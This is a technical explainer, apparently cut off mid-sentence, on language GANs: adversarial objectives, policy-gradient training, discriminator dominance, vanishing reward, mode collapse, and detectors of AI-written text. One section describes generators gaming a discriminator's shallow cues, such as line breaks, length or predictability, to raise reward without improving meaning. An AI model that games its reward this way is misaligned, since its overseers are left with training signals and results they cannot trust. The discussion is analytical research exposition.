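# Discriminator dominance, vanishing reward and mode collapse in language GANs

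## What is a language GAN, and what does its generator learn from?

A language GAN (generative adversarial network) trains a text generator using feedback from a second neural network, the discriminator. The discriminator reads real and generated text and estimates how likely each piece is to be real. Training then adjusts the generator so that its text gets higher estimates. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) and tested them on images.

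Researchers built language GANs mainly between 2016 and about 2020, and the results mostly disappointed them. The discriminator often separated real from generated text so easily that its scores carried little information, and many generators ended up producing a narrow range of output. Interest returned in 2025, when Chi, Wu and colleagues trained a modern chat model against a discriminator in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*.

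### Tokens and likelihood training

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens: words, parts of words or characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole text $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ is the product of these steps:

$$q(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The same formula covers answers to a prompt, except that each step also depends on the prompt (Gârbacea and Mei, *Neural Language Generation*, 2020). To write a text, the model repeatedly draws a token from its probabilities and appends it to the text. Even the 5,700-word vocabulary of one news corpus used in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* (de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) allows about $10^{75}$ sequences of twenty words.

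The usual way to fit such a model is likelihood training. At each position in a real text, training raises the probability the model gives to the next token. If $p$ is the distribution of real text, the objective is to maximise the average of $\log q(x)$ over texts $x$ drawn from $p$. The method is dependable in large part because every token in the data provides feedback.

Researchers first looked for alternatives to likelihood training because of exposure bias. During likelihood training, the model sees only real prefixes, but in use it must continue its own, where one odd token can lead to worse ones. Caccia and Larochelle (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, later found that exposure bias was a smaller problem than the difficulties of GAN training.

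### The adversarial objective

A GAN replaces the comparison with real next tokens by a game between two networks. The discriminator $D$ outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that a text is real. The two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{q} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[\log(1 - D(x))]$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real texts scores near 1, and the second is high when it gives generated texts scores near 0. Training alternates between a few updates of the discriminator and one update of the generator.

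The best possible discriminator for a given generator has a simple form. Hold $q$ fixed and write the objective as a sum over texts, in which each text $x$ contributes

$$p(x) \log D(x) + q(x) \log(1 - D(x))$$

The discriminator can choose its score for each text separately, so it is enough to maximise this expression one text at a time. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives $p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 - D(x))$, and therefore

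$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

An ideal discriminator gives a score of 0.8 to a sentence that is four times as common in real text as in the generator's output, 0.5 to a sentence equally common in both, and 0 to one that only the generator produces. The score thus measures the ratio of $p$ to $q$, and the generator learns from this ratio. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that against such a discriminator the generator does best by matching the data exactly, at which point every text scores 0.5. Their proof assumes a perfect discriminator and direct control over $q$. Real training has finite samples and adjusts network weights rather than $q$ itself, so the guarantee does not carry over.

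### Why sampling words blocks the gradient

In an image GAN, the generator turns random noise into pixel values through a smooth function. The discriminator's score has a derivative with respect to every pixel, which indicates whether making that pixel slightly brighter or darker would make the image look more real. The chain rule carries this information back to the generator's weights.

When a GAN generates text, the chain of derivatives from the discriminator back to the generator breaks where a token is sampled. A tiny change in the generator's probabilities usually leaves the sampled token the same, so the derivative is zero. Occasionally the token changes to a different one, and at that point the derivative does not exist. A derivative with respect to the token would not help much either, because the vocabulary has no word a hundredth of a step away from "cat".

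Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) lists three ways around the obstacle. The generator can output continuous values, such as word embeddings, that are later decoded into words. It can replace discrete sampling with a smooth approximation, the Gumbel-softmax, which Kusner and Hernández-Lobato tried in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution* (2016). Or it can use REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm from reinforcement learning. REINFORCE gives unbiased gradients, but they are noisier than the biased ones from smooth approximations. Most well-known language GANs use policy gradients.

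### Policy gradient, baseline and advantage

The policy gradient needs only a number for each sampled text, the reward $R(x)$. In a language GAN this is the discriminator's score or some function of it. The formula is

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\theta}[R(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\theta}[R(x) \, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. It follows from the identity $\nabla q = q \, \nabla \log q$. In practice the generator writes some texts, the discriminator scores them, and the update raises the log-probability of each text in proportion to its score.

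This signal is much less informative than the one in an image GAN, which gives the generator a direction of improvement for every pixel. The text generator gets only one score for the text it samples. It receives no real text in the adversarial phase, so it can learn about the data only through that score.

The estimate is also noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every sampled text gets a push upwards, bad ones included, and only the differences between pushes matter. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. The result is the advantage, which is positive for samples better than the baseline and negative for worse ones. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled text, the subtraction leaves the average gradient untouched, because the probabilities always sum to one:

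$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_\theta}[b \, \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(x)] = b \, \nabla_\theta \sum_x q_\theta(x) = b \, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

A well-chosen baseline reduces the variance, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as the central difficulty of the approach. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used a running average of past rewards as their baseline.

Current systems often compute the baseline from a group of answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ and sets

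$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

This avoids training a separate network, typically about as large as the generator, to predict rewards. The method is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model of human preferences supplies the reward. Chi and colleagues apply it to discriminator scores in groups of eight.

Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Dividing all four rewards by a thousand leaves the advantages unchanged, so differences too small to mean anything can still produce a full-sized update. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias towards prompts whose answers vary little in reward. Dr. GRPO, a widely used variant, drops the division by the standard deviation for this kind of reason, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement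 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

### One round of SeqGAN

SeqGAN, which Yu, Zhang and colleagues described in *SeqGAN* (2016) and published at the AAAI conference in February 2017, set the pattern for much of the field. Its generator is a recurrent network and its discriminator a convolutional one. Training begins with likelihood training of the generator on real text. The discriminator then learns to tell real text from the output of this pretrained generator. After that, the adversarial rounds begin:

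1. The generator writes a complete sequence, token by token.
2. Rollouts supply a reward for each token. The discriminator can judge only finished sequences, so to value the fifth token the system keeps the first five, lets a copy of the generator complete the sequence $N$ times, and averages the discriminator's scores for the $N$ completions. The last token needs no rollout and simply takes the score of the finished sequence.
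3. The generator takes a policy-gradient step, which raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to its averaged score.
4. The discriminator trains again, on real texts and an equal number of fresh samples from the updated generator.

Rollouts take a lot of computation, since a sequence of 20 tokens needs $19N$ extra completions for a single update. They divide credit among the tokens to some extent, so a token after which most completions look fake gets a low reward even if the original sequence happened to end well.

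Yu and colleagues tested SeqGAN using a randomly initialised network in place of real text. The network generated 10,000 training sequences of 20 tokens each, and it could also compute the probability of any sequence a trained generator produced. These probabilities gave a negative log-likelihood score, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 8.736, likelihood training 9.038 and random tokens 10.310. The gain over likelihood training is real, but the measure ignores variety, so a generator that only repeated the single most probable sequence would have beaten all three.

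### Two ways to be wrong about a distribution

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, comes in two directions, and they disagree about which mistakes are serious:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

A toy language has just two sentences, "It is raining" and "The train is late", each making up half of all real text. One generator writes only the first sentence. Another writes each sentence 40% of the time and gibberish the remaining 20%.

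| Generator | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Half and half, like the data | 0 | 0 |
| Only "It is raining" | infinite | 0.69 |
| 40%, 40% and 20% gibberish | 0.22 | infinite |

Forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability for a real sentence approaches zero, but it adds only a small penalty for gibberish. Reverse KL does the opposite. Likelihood training minimises forward KL, so a model too weak to match the data tends to cover all of it and produce some nonsense as well. In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) argued that reverse KL is closer to what people object to when they read samples, and that the GAN objective lies between the two. This made adversarial training look attractive for text.

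GANs' lack of variety more likely comes from the training procedure than from their objective's resemblance to reverse KL. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* points out that image GANs built to minimise forward KL also produce few kinds of output, and that GANs often drop more of the data than reverse KL would favour. The table supports the second point. Reverse KL is lower for the faithful generator than for the one with a single sentence, so it does not favour dropping either sentence when a generator can write both.

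Variety also depends on the temperature, $\tau$, which is set when sampling rather than during training. It rescales the model's probabilities by raising each one to the power $1/\tau$ and then normalising them to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Lowering the temperature therefore makes text safer and more uniform, while raising it makes text more varied and more error-prone. The temperature of any likelihood-trained model can be changed without retraining, and Caccia and Larochelle showed that lowering it could be enough to beat language GANs on measures of quality alone.

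### Three failures

Discriminator dominance occurs when the discriminator recognises nearly every generated text as generated. Vanishing reward occurs when the generator's samples get nearly equal rewards, so the reward no longer separates better samples from worse ones. Mode collapse occurs when the generator loses variety and covers only a small part of the text it should be able to produce. A "mode" is a peak of the distribution, such as a topic or a common phrasing.

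A dominant discriminator can still give the generator a useful reward. If it scores every generated text between 0.1 and 0.4, it classifies them all as generated but still ranks them. The reward becomes less useful as the discriminator grows more confident and its scores cluster near zero. Yu and colleagues saw this when they cut the generator's likelihood training to 20 epochs (passes through the data), far too few for it to converge. The discriminator rejected the near-random output with high confidence, almost every token received the same low reward, and the generator improved slowly and erratically.

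Discriminator dominance can plausibly contribute to mode collapse as well. Suppose 99 of 100 samples score near zero and one scores 0.3. The update then consists almost entirely of making that one text more likely, so the next batch contains more texts like it, and the process repeats. *Neural Text Generation* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) attributes SeqGAN's mode collapse to the way the policy gradient keeps raising the probability of tokens the discriminator rates highly.

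A generator can also collapse because its discriminator is out of date, so collapse does not prove that the discriminator was too strong. In the language with two sentences, a generator might write "It is raining" 40% of the time and "The train is late" 60%. The ideal discriminator scores them 0.56 and 0.45. If the discriminator then stays fixed while the generator trains, the generator earns the highest average reward by writing "It is raining" every time. Once the discriminator catches up, that sentence scores only 0.33 and the abandoned one scores 1, so the generator should swing back. But a policy gradient can reward only sentences the generator samples, and one that has almost disappeared from its output may take a very long time to return. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that training the generator too far between discriminator updates could cause this kind of collapse, which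 they called "the Helvetica scenario".

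## Why is generated text so easy to tell from real text?

A generator can be nearly right at every word and still produce texts that are easy to recognise. Each token carries a little evidence about its source, and over a few hundred tokens the evidence adds up. The ideal discriminator's score depends only on the ratio of $p(x)$ to $q(x)$, and the logarithm of that ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}$$

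On average, the sum is negative for generated text and positive for real text. As the text gets longer, the sum tends to move further from zero, and the ideal score gets closer to 0 or 1.

### How small differences add up

In a hypothetical example, half the tokens in real text are common words and half are rare words, while 60% of the generator's tokens are common and 40% are rare. We treat the tokens as independent to keep the arithmetic simple. With equal numbers of real and generated tokens to judge, a guess based on one token is right at most 55% of the time.

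The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how much two distributions overlap:

$$\rho = \sum_w \sqrt{p(w) \, q(w)}$$

The overlap $\rho$ between two token distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no tokens in common. In the example it is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.6} + \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.4}$, or about 0.995. For texts of $n$ independent tokens, the overlap is $\rho^n$.

This overlap limits how often the best discriminator can be wrong. That discriminator assigns each text to its more probable source, so its error rate is half the sum of $\min(p(x), q(x))$ over all texts. Because the smaller of two probabilities never exceeds the square root of their product, the error rate is at most $\rho^n / 2$ and the accuracy is at least $1 - \rho^n / 2$.

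| Tokens | Overlap of whole texts | Best accuracy, at least | Best accuracy with the common and rare words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 55% | 67% |
| 200 | 0.37 | 82% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The guarantee in the third column holds for any two sources with an overlap of 0.995 per token. In the example, the discriminator does better than the guarantee just by counting common words.

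In practice, tokens are not independent. A text that has used one stock phrase is more likely to use another, so later tokens partly repeat the evidence from earlier ones and the total evidence grows more slowly. Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes, which makes the evidence grow faster.

Detection accuracy rises with text length in practice. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, a pretrained network often used for classification, to recognise the output of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. When GPT-2 sampled from all or nearly all of its distribution, accuracy rose from 55% on 2-token excerpts to about 81% on 192-token excerpts.

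*ColdGANs* (Scialom et al., 2020) measured how much of this rise comes from exposure bias, where a generator's mistakes build on each other as it continues its own text. The generator either wrote normally or predicted each token from the real text before it, so that it never had to continue its own mistakes. The discriminator's accuracy rose with length in both conditions, and it rose more when the generator wrote normally. Exposure bias therefore seems to explain part of the discriminator's success, but the discriminator also did well without it.

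### Why the discriminator has the easier task

A discriminator can recognize generated text from a single clear mistake, so the generator has to get every token right. If a generator makes an unmistakable error once in every hundred tokens, only 13% of its 200-token texts are free of errors. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 makes such errors hard to avoid. Scialom and colleagues cite an estimate that, when 20 tokens are sampled this way, at least one comes from the unreliable tail of the distribution more than 99.96% of the time.

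A network trained to classify text can also detect differences that are barely reflected in the generator's own probabilities. *Real or Fake?* (Bakhtin, Gross et al., 2019) compared real 160-token passages with versions in which a generator had rewritten only 20 or 40 tokens at one end. A discriminator with as many weights as the generator told them apart with 91.7% accuracy on books and 88.4% on news. Classifying them by the generator's own likelihood gave accuracies of only 57.1% and 50.8%.

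A small corpus gives the discriminator another advantage, which does not help the generator. Generated sentences almost never match a real training text exactly, so a discriminator with enough weights can memorise the real training texts and reject everything else, including good new sentences. Its accuracy is then high on the training texts but drops on real texts it has not seen. Bakhtin and colleagues blamed this kind of overfitting for an accuracy of only 76.4% on Wikipedia passages. Their Wikipedia corpus had 113 million tokens, compared with 21.7 billion for news.

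A discriminator can recognise some generators from the form of their output alone. It receives each real word as a list of numbers, with a 1 for that word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. A generator that uses the Gumbel-softmax produces a blend instead, such as 0.6 of "cat", 0.3 of "dog" and 0.1 of "car". The discriminator can therefore detect generated text by checking whether the largest number is less than 1, regardless of what the words mean.

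### Cues in the text of early models

*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) introduced a tool that shows how predictable each word of a text is. At each position, a language model ranks the whole vocabulary from the most to the least probable next word, and the tool colours the actual word by its rank. Generated text consisted mostly of high-ranking words. Human-written text contained words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often.

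A simple classifier that received only the share of words in each of four rank bands reached an AUROC of 0.87. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random generated text a higher score for being generated than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier based on which words appeared reached only 0.63. The colours also helped 35 students raise their accuracy from 54% to 72%.

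These numbers depend heavily on the human texts used for comparison. The human texts in GLTR came from children's books, newspapers and scientific abstracts. When Ippolito and colleagues tried the same four rank bands on web text similar to GPT-2's training data, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.56. The GLTR classifier had probably learned partly to tell genres apart.

Many cues came from how people sampled from the models. Top-k sampling allows only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step, for example 40. Nucleus sampling allows the most probable tokens up to a total probability of $p$, for example 0.96. Both methods remove the odd word choices that readers notice, but the resulting lack of unlikely words is also a cue.

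*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) explains why text from nucleus sampling is easier to detect when it is longer. Nucleus sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability is at least $p$. With $p = 0.96$, every generated token falls in that set. If the probabilities from Grover, the paper's news generator, were accurate, a token written by a person would fall in the set with probability of about 0.96. All the tokens of a 200-token human text would do so with probability of about $0.96^{200}$, or 1 in 3,500. Sampling from the full distribution avoids this trace but produces more errors. Grover's articles were hardest to detect with $p$ between about 0.94 and 0.98.

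People and automatic detectors relied on different cues. In tests on 192-token excerpts, Ippolito and colleagues found that BERT was 88% accurate on top-k samples and 79% accurate on samples from the full distribution. University students who had practised on ten examples were 64% accurate on top-k samples and 71% accurate on the full distribution. Top-k sampling reduces the contradictions, false statements and changes of topic that the students noticed, but it strengthens the statistical traces that BERT relied on.

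### How well detectors transfer

The discriminator in a GAN trains on the output of the generator it judges, which is about the most favourable condition a detector can have. Results under less favourable conditions give some idea of what detectors learn.

Bakhtin and colleagues found that changing the generator's architecture moderately reduced a discriminator's accuracy. A discriminator trained on a convolutional network's output was 81.2% accurate on a small transformer's output, compared with 87.9% for one trained on that transformer's output. Changing the subject matter reduced accuracy much more. A discriminator trained on news was 88.4% accurate on news, 65.5% on Wikipedia and 60.6% on books. Training on all three corpora restored accuracy on each. In a follow-up, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020), Bakhtin, Deng and colleagues concluded that discriminators reliably recognise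 a model's output when they have access to the model's training data, and "guardedly" when they do not.

The relative size of the two networks matters as well. Zellers and colleagues turned Grover models of three sizes into discriminators and tested each against generators of the same three sizes. The table gives the discriminators' accuracy on single articles, using the sampling threshold that made detection hardest for each pair.

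| Discriminator size | Generator with 1.5 billion weights | Generator with 355 million | Generator with 124 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

When the discriminator and generator were the same size, the discriminator was right about 90% of the time. A smaller discriminator was less accurate, though still far better than guessing. The discriminator's design also mattered. BERT, with 340 million weights, was right only 68.0% of the time against the largest generator. Zellers and colleagues suggest that Grover detected its own kind of text best because it could best estimate where the truncated tail began.

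Detectors transferred worst when the sampling method changed. Ippolito and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on top-k samples was 90.1% accurate on them but 43.8% accurate on samples from the full distribution, which is worse than guessing. Scialom and colleagues found the same effect with temperature. Their discriminator, trained on summaries sampled at a temperature of 1, gave such summaries an average probability of 0.23 of being human. It gave 0.76 to near-greedy summaries, for which the same generator picked the most probable token at each step, and 0.79 to real ones.

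In *Real or Fake?*, the discriminator rated blocks of random tokens as more real than real text. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that it had learned the regularities of generated text rather than those of real text, so it accepted anything unlike its generator's output as real. Such a discriminator can still classify text from a known generator, but this flaw is serious when its score is used as a reward.

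### What separates current models from people

Rank and probability have since become much less useful for detecting generated text. *SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 17 models released between December 2022 and May 2026, with posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange as the human text. A detector based on token ranks had an AUROC of 0.86 on Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, but only 0.70 on the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6.

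Formatting has become a better cue over the same period. Zhang and colleagues built a classifier from 97 features of punctuation, spacing, Markdown (the markup that produces headings and bold text), formulas and code. None of these features concerns what a text means, yet the mean AUROC was 0.983. The classifier relied heavily on spacing. When the researchers removed all spaces and line breaks, the mean fell to 0.889, although it was still 0.97 for GPT-5.4 mini. They ran this test because a classifier trained with spacing features tends to underuse the other 91.

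Chat training seems to produce much of this fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues compared five model families before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. With spacing removed, the detector's mean AUROC rose from 0.771 before tuning to 0.917 after it. Models from different providers have also converged on similar habits. A classifier trained only on GPT-4o mini kept an AUROC of at least 0.85 on every later flagship model, but fell below 0.7 on models from before 2024. The comparison may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, because forum users have their own formatting habits.

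Word choice and grammar also distinguish generated text from real text. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) gave a linear classifier only 14 measures of style. Its accuracy exceeded 90% in all five kinds of text they tried, from Wikipedia articles to short stories. It also exceeded 90% for seven of eight open models, and was 79% for the other, GPT-OSS 120B. Differences in vocabulary were the most consistent. Within a document, the models used more varied words than people did, and used them in more even proportions.

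Other studies point to phrases and sentence structure:

- *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts stock phrases in a book written by a language model. "Despite these challenges" occurs 16 times and "I began to" more than fifty. In a larger comparison, 69% of the longest word sequences it counted were distinct in generated text, against 89% in human text.
- *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) finds more commas, fewer brackets and fewer function words such as "the" and "of" in scientific text that a model has reworked.
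- *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) applies a simple classifier to counts of grammatical features and reports an AUROC above 0.9 in every type of text tested.
- *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar features to sort statistics reports by students, experts and language models, with 99.5% accuracy.

Shan and colleagues found more variety in generated text and *Literary Non-Style* found less, but they measured different things. A model can vary its words within one document and still repeat the same phrases across many. In the scientific texts, though, the human versions tended to have the more varied vocabulary. Whether a cue points to human or generated text evidently depends on the genre and the measure used, so a cue learned on one collection of text may mislead on another.

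Detectors that read the whole text do better still, and they no longer need special training. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models whether a person or an AI had written a document. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human ones, matching Pangram 4.1, a leading commercial detector. The documents averaged 751 words, long enough for small differences to accumulate.

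Language models have only recently become good at recognising generated text. On a smaller sample, Desai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2, from 2025, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Accuracy rose even though models also became better writers over those two years.

### Must detection fail as models improve?

Two papers from 2023 disagree about whether detection can keep working. Both start from the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of texts. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit that no detector can exceed:

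$$\text{AUROC} \leq \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

If the total variation (TV) distance between human and generated text is 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC of at most 0.68. "Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?" argues that better models produce text closer to human text, so TV shrinks and detection becomes unreliable.

The mathematics is sound, but the argument also assumes that TV shrinks. Nobody can compute TV directly for long texts because there are too many possible texts, so Sadasivan and colleagues used simplified tests. They trained small networks on artificial sequences of three tokens and compared four sizes of GPT-2 after reducing its vocabulary to five groups of tokens. In both tests, TV fell as the models grew.

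Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but consider it too pessimistic, because a detector may have more than one short text to go on. If it receives $n$ independent samples from the same source, the distance between the two possible sources of the whole collection grows:

$$\text{TV}_n \approx 1 - e^{-nI}$$

Here $I$ is the Chernoff information, which is greater than zero whenever the two distributions differ. It is at least $-\log \rho$, so this argument generalizes the worked example. When the distance is small, the number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/\text{TV}^2$. If a model halves its distance from human text, the detector therefore needs about four times as many samples.

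Their experiments agree with the theory. A basic classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 with one text to 0.97 with two texts from the same source. They also estimated that the best possible detector's AUROC would rise from 0.58 with single words to 0.97 with six-word sequences.

The two results are compatible. The limit applies to all the text the detector receives, and TV is larger for a thousand posts than for one sentence. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), also notes that the pessimistic conclusion does not account for text length or the number of texts. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a social media account, where a detector can read many posts, but a detector given only a single short comment has no more text to collect.

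Better models therefore raise the amount of text a detector needs. In the worked example, increasing the generator's overlap per token from 0.995 to 0.9995 increases the text needed for a guaranteed accuracy of 82% from 200 tokens to 2,000. Detection would fail in practice if it needed more text than ordinary documents contain. The results of Desai and colleagues suggest that this had not happened by late 2026.

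One likely reason is that developers train chat models to be helpful and pleasant to read as well as to imitate people. This extra training moves their text away from the human average, as the effect of instruction tuning on formatting suggests. The models in Sadasivan and colleagues' tests were trained only by imitation, so the premise that the distance between generated and human text is shrinking is more plausible for them.

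In a language GAN, the discriminator can train on as many samples as the generator can write, but it usually has to score each text separately, so how confident it can be depends on the text's length. Its scores can be much less uncertain for a modern chat model's answers, which are often hundreds of tokens long, than for twenty-token sentences.

### What a shallow cue teaches the generator

The policy gradient makes high-scoring texts more likely, whatever the reason for their scores. If a discriminator relies on line breaks, the generator can earn more reward by changing where it puts them. A sensible answer and an absurd one with the same layout would receive nearly the same reward, so training would do little to favour the sensible one.

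A co-trained discriminator partly corrects this. Once the generator uses line breaks as people do, they no longer separate the two sources, and the discriminator has to find another difference. Each round can remove a real flaw, but there are many superficial cues, and the generator may spend most of its training on them before meaning becomes the most useful cue left. A frozen discriminator never moves on to another cue, so the generator can keep exploiting the first.

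The generator also learns from the discriminator's errors. The discriminator that gave near-greedy summaries a score of 0.76 would reward a generator for writing the most predictable text it could, at least until the next discriminator update. A discriminator's reliance on length can mislead the generator in the same way. In *Judge the Judges*, Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019) mention a dialogue discriminator that preferred longer replies and rarer language, and discriminators in other experiments relied on the length of stories.

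An experiment by Gârbacea and colleagues suggests that such rewards had made the language GANs of the time better at fooling classifiers than people. They collected product reviews from twelve generators, including SeqGAN and three other GAN-based systems, and tested how well 900 people and seven classifiers could pick out the generated ones. Individual human judgements were 66.6% accurate. The GANs' reviews were among the hardest for the classifiers to recognise but were easy for people. Across all twelve generators, none of the classifiers' rankings agreed with the human ranking, and generators that did well against the classifiers tended to do worse with people.

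Low variety was probably one of the cues the classifiers used. The least varied generators were the easiest for the classifiers to recognise and the most convincing to people, who saw only a few reviews from each. A network trained only by maximum likelihood and sampled at a temperature of 1 did about as well against the classifiers as the GANs.

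## What happens to the generator's reward when the discriminator is nearly always right?

A discriminator that recognises nearly all generated texts gives almost all of them scores close to zero. Papers usually call the result a "vanishing gradient", but the name covers two problems. In an image GAN, the generator learns from the derivative of the discriminator's score, and that derivative can shrink towards zero. In a language GAN trained by policy gradient, no derivative passes through the discriminator, and the generator stops learning when its samples get nearly equal rewards, whether low or high.

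### When the derivative passes through the discriminator

The last step of a discriminator turns an unrestricted number, the logit $s$, into a probability with the sigmoid function, $D = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a logit of −6.9 gives 0.001. The slope of the sigmoid is $D(1 - D)$. In the original objective the generator minimises $\log(1 - D)$, and the chain rule gives

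$$\frac{d}{ds} \log(1 - D) = -\frac{D(1 - D)}{1 - D} = -D$$

The slope goes to zero together with $D$. When the discriminator scores a sample at 0.001, the generator gets a thousandth of the push it would get at a score near 1, although this is the sample that most needs to change. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed the problem in 2014 and recommended that the generator minimise $-\log D$ instead:

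$$\frac{d}{ds} (-\log D) = -\frac{D(1 - D)}{D} = -(1 - D)$$

At a discriminator score of $D = 0.001$, the slope of $-\log D$ with respect to the logit has a size of 0.999. Both $-\log D$ and $\log(1-D)$ fall as the logit rises, so their slopes have the same sign, but the slope of $-\log D$ is steepest for the samples that the discriminator rejects most confidently.

The full derivative is a product of three factors: the slope of the loss with respect to the logit, how the logit changes with the sample, and how the sample changes with the generator's weights. If the logit is nearly flat around the generated samples, the second factor is small, so the generator gets little gradient even with a good loss function.

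Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, proved that such flat discriminators exist whenever real and generated data are fully separable. If the two kinds of data occupy closed, bounded regions with no point in common, some smooth discriminator scores every real point 1 and every generated point 0, and its slope is zero throughout both regions. The result also holds for thin surfaces in a high-dimensional space that cross without lining up, which is how Arjovsky and Bottou picture real and generated images. They then bounded the generator's gradient under the original loss:

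$$\left\| \nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D)] \right\| < M \frac{\epsilon}{1 - \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the trained discriminator is from the perfect one, in both its scores and its slopes, and $M$ measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. As the discriminator improves, $\epsilon$ shrinks and the gradient shrinks with it.

Arjovsky and Bottou trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator. The discriminator's accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates, and its error fell quickly even against the 25-epoch generator, whose images were already good. After 4,000 discriminator updates, the generator's gradient under the original loss had fallen by as much as five orders of magnitude.

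With the $-\log D$ loss, the gradient grew but also became noisier, and following it made the images worse. The gradient of this loss is $-\nabla D / D$. On generated samples, a perfect discriminator should have both $\nabla D$ and $D$ equal to zero, so when the discriminator is nearly perfect, both values are mostly approximation error. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that averaging over more samples does not make the estimate steadier. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that independence is too strong an assumption, so the experiment is better evidence than this derivation.

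The alternative loss also changes what the generator optimises. It splits into two parts:

$$-\log D = \log \frac{1 - D}{D} - \log(1 - D)$$

With an ideal discriminator, the gradient of the non-saturating generator loss has two parts. The first follows the gradient of reverse KL, and the second pushes against the original GAN objective, driving the generator away from the data. Arjovsky and Bottou attributed GANs' lack of variety to the reverse KL term, but image GANs based on forward KL lack variety too.

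In *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) objected that much of the criticism of "standard" GANs applied only to the $\log(1 - D)$ loss, which few people used in practice. They tested a thought experiment of Arjovsky and Bottou's, with real data along one line and generated data along a parallel one. Because the lines never overlap, the divergence behind the original objective gives no useful gradient, but a GAN with the $-\log D$ loss still moved its line onto the data. Five discriminator updates per generator update did no harm. A hundred gave worse results than one, five or ten, which fits Arjovsky and Bottou's finding that a nearly perfect discriminator gives a large but unreliable gradient. In *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation*, Shen (2022) calls this a dilemma, since a weak discriminator keeps the gradient from vanishing but points the generator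 towards the wrong objective.

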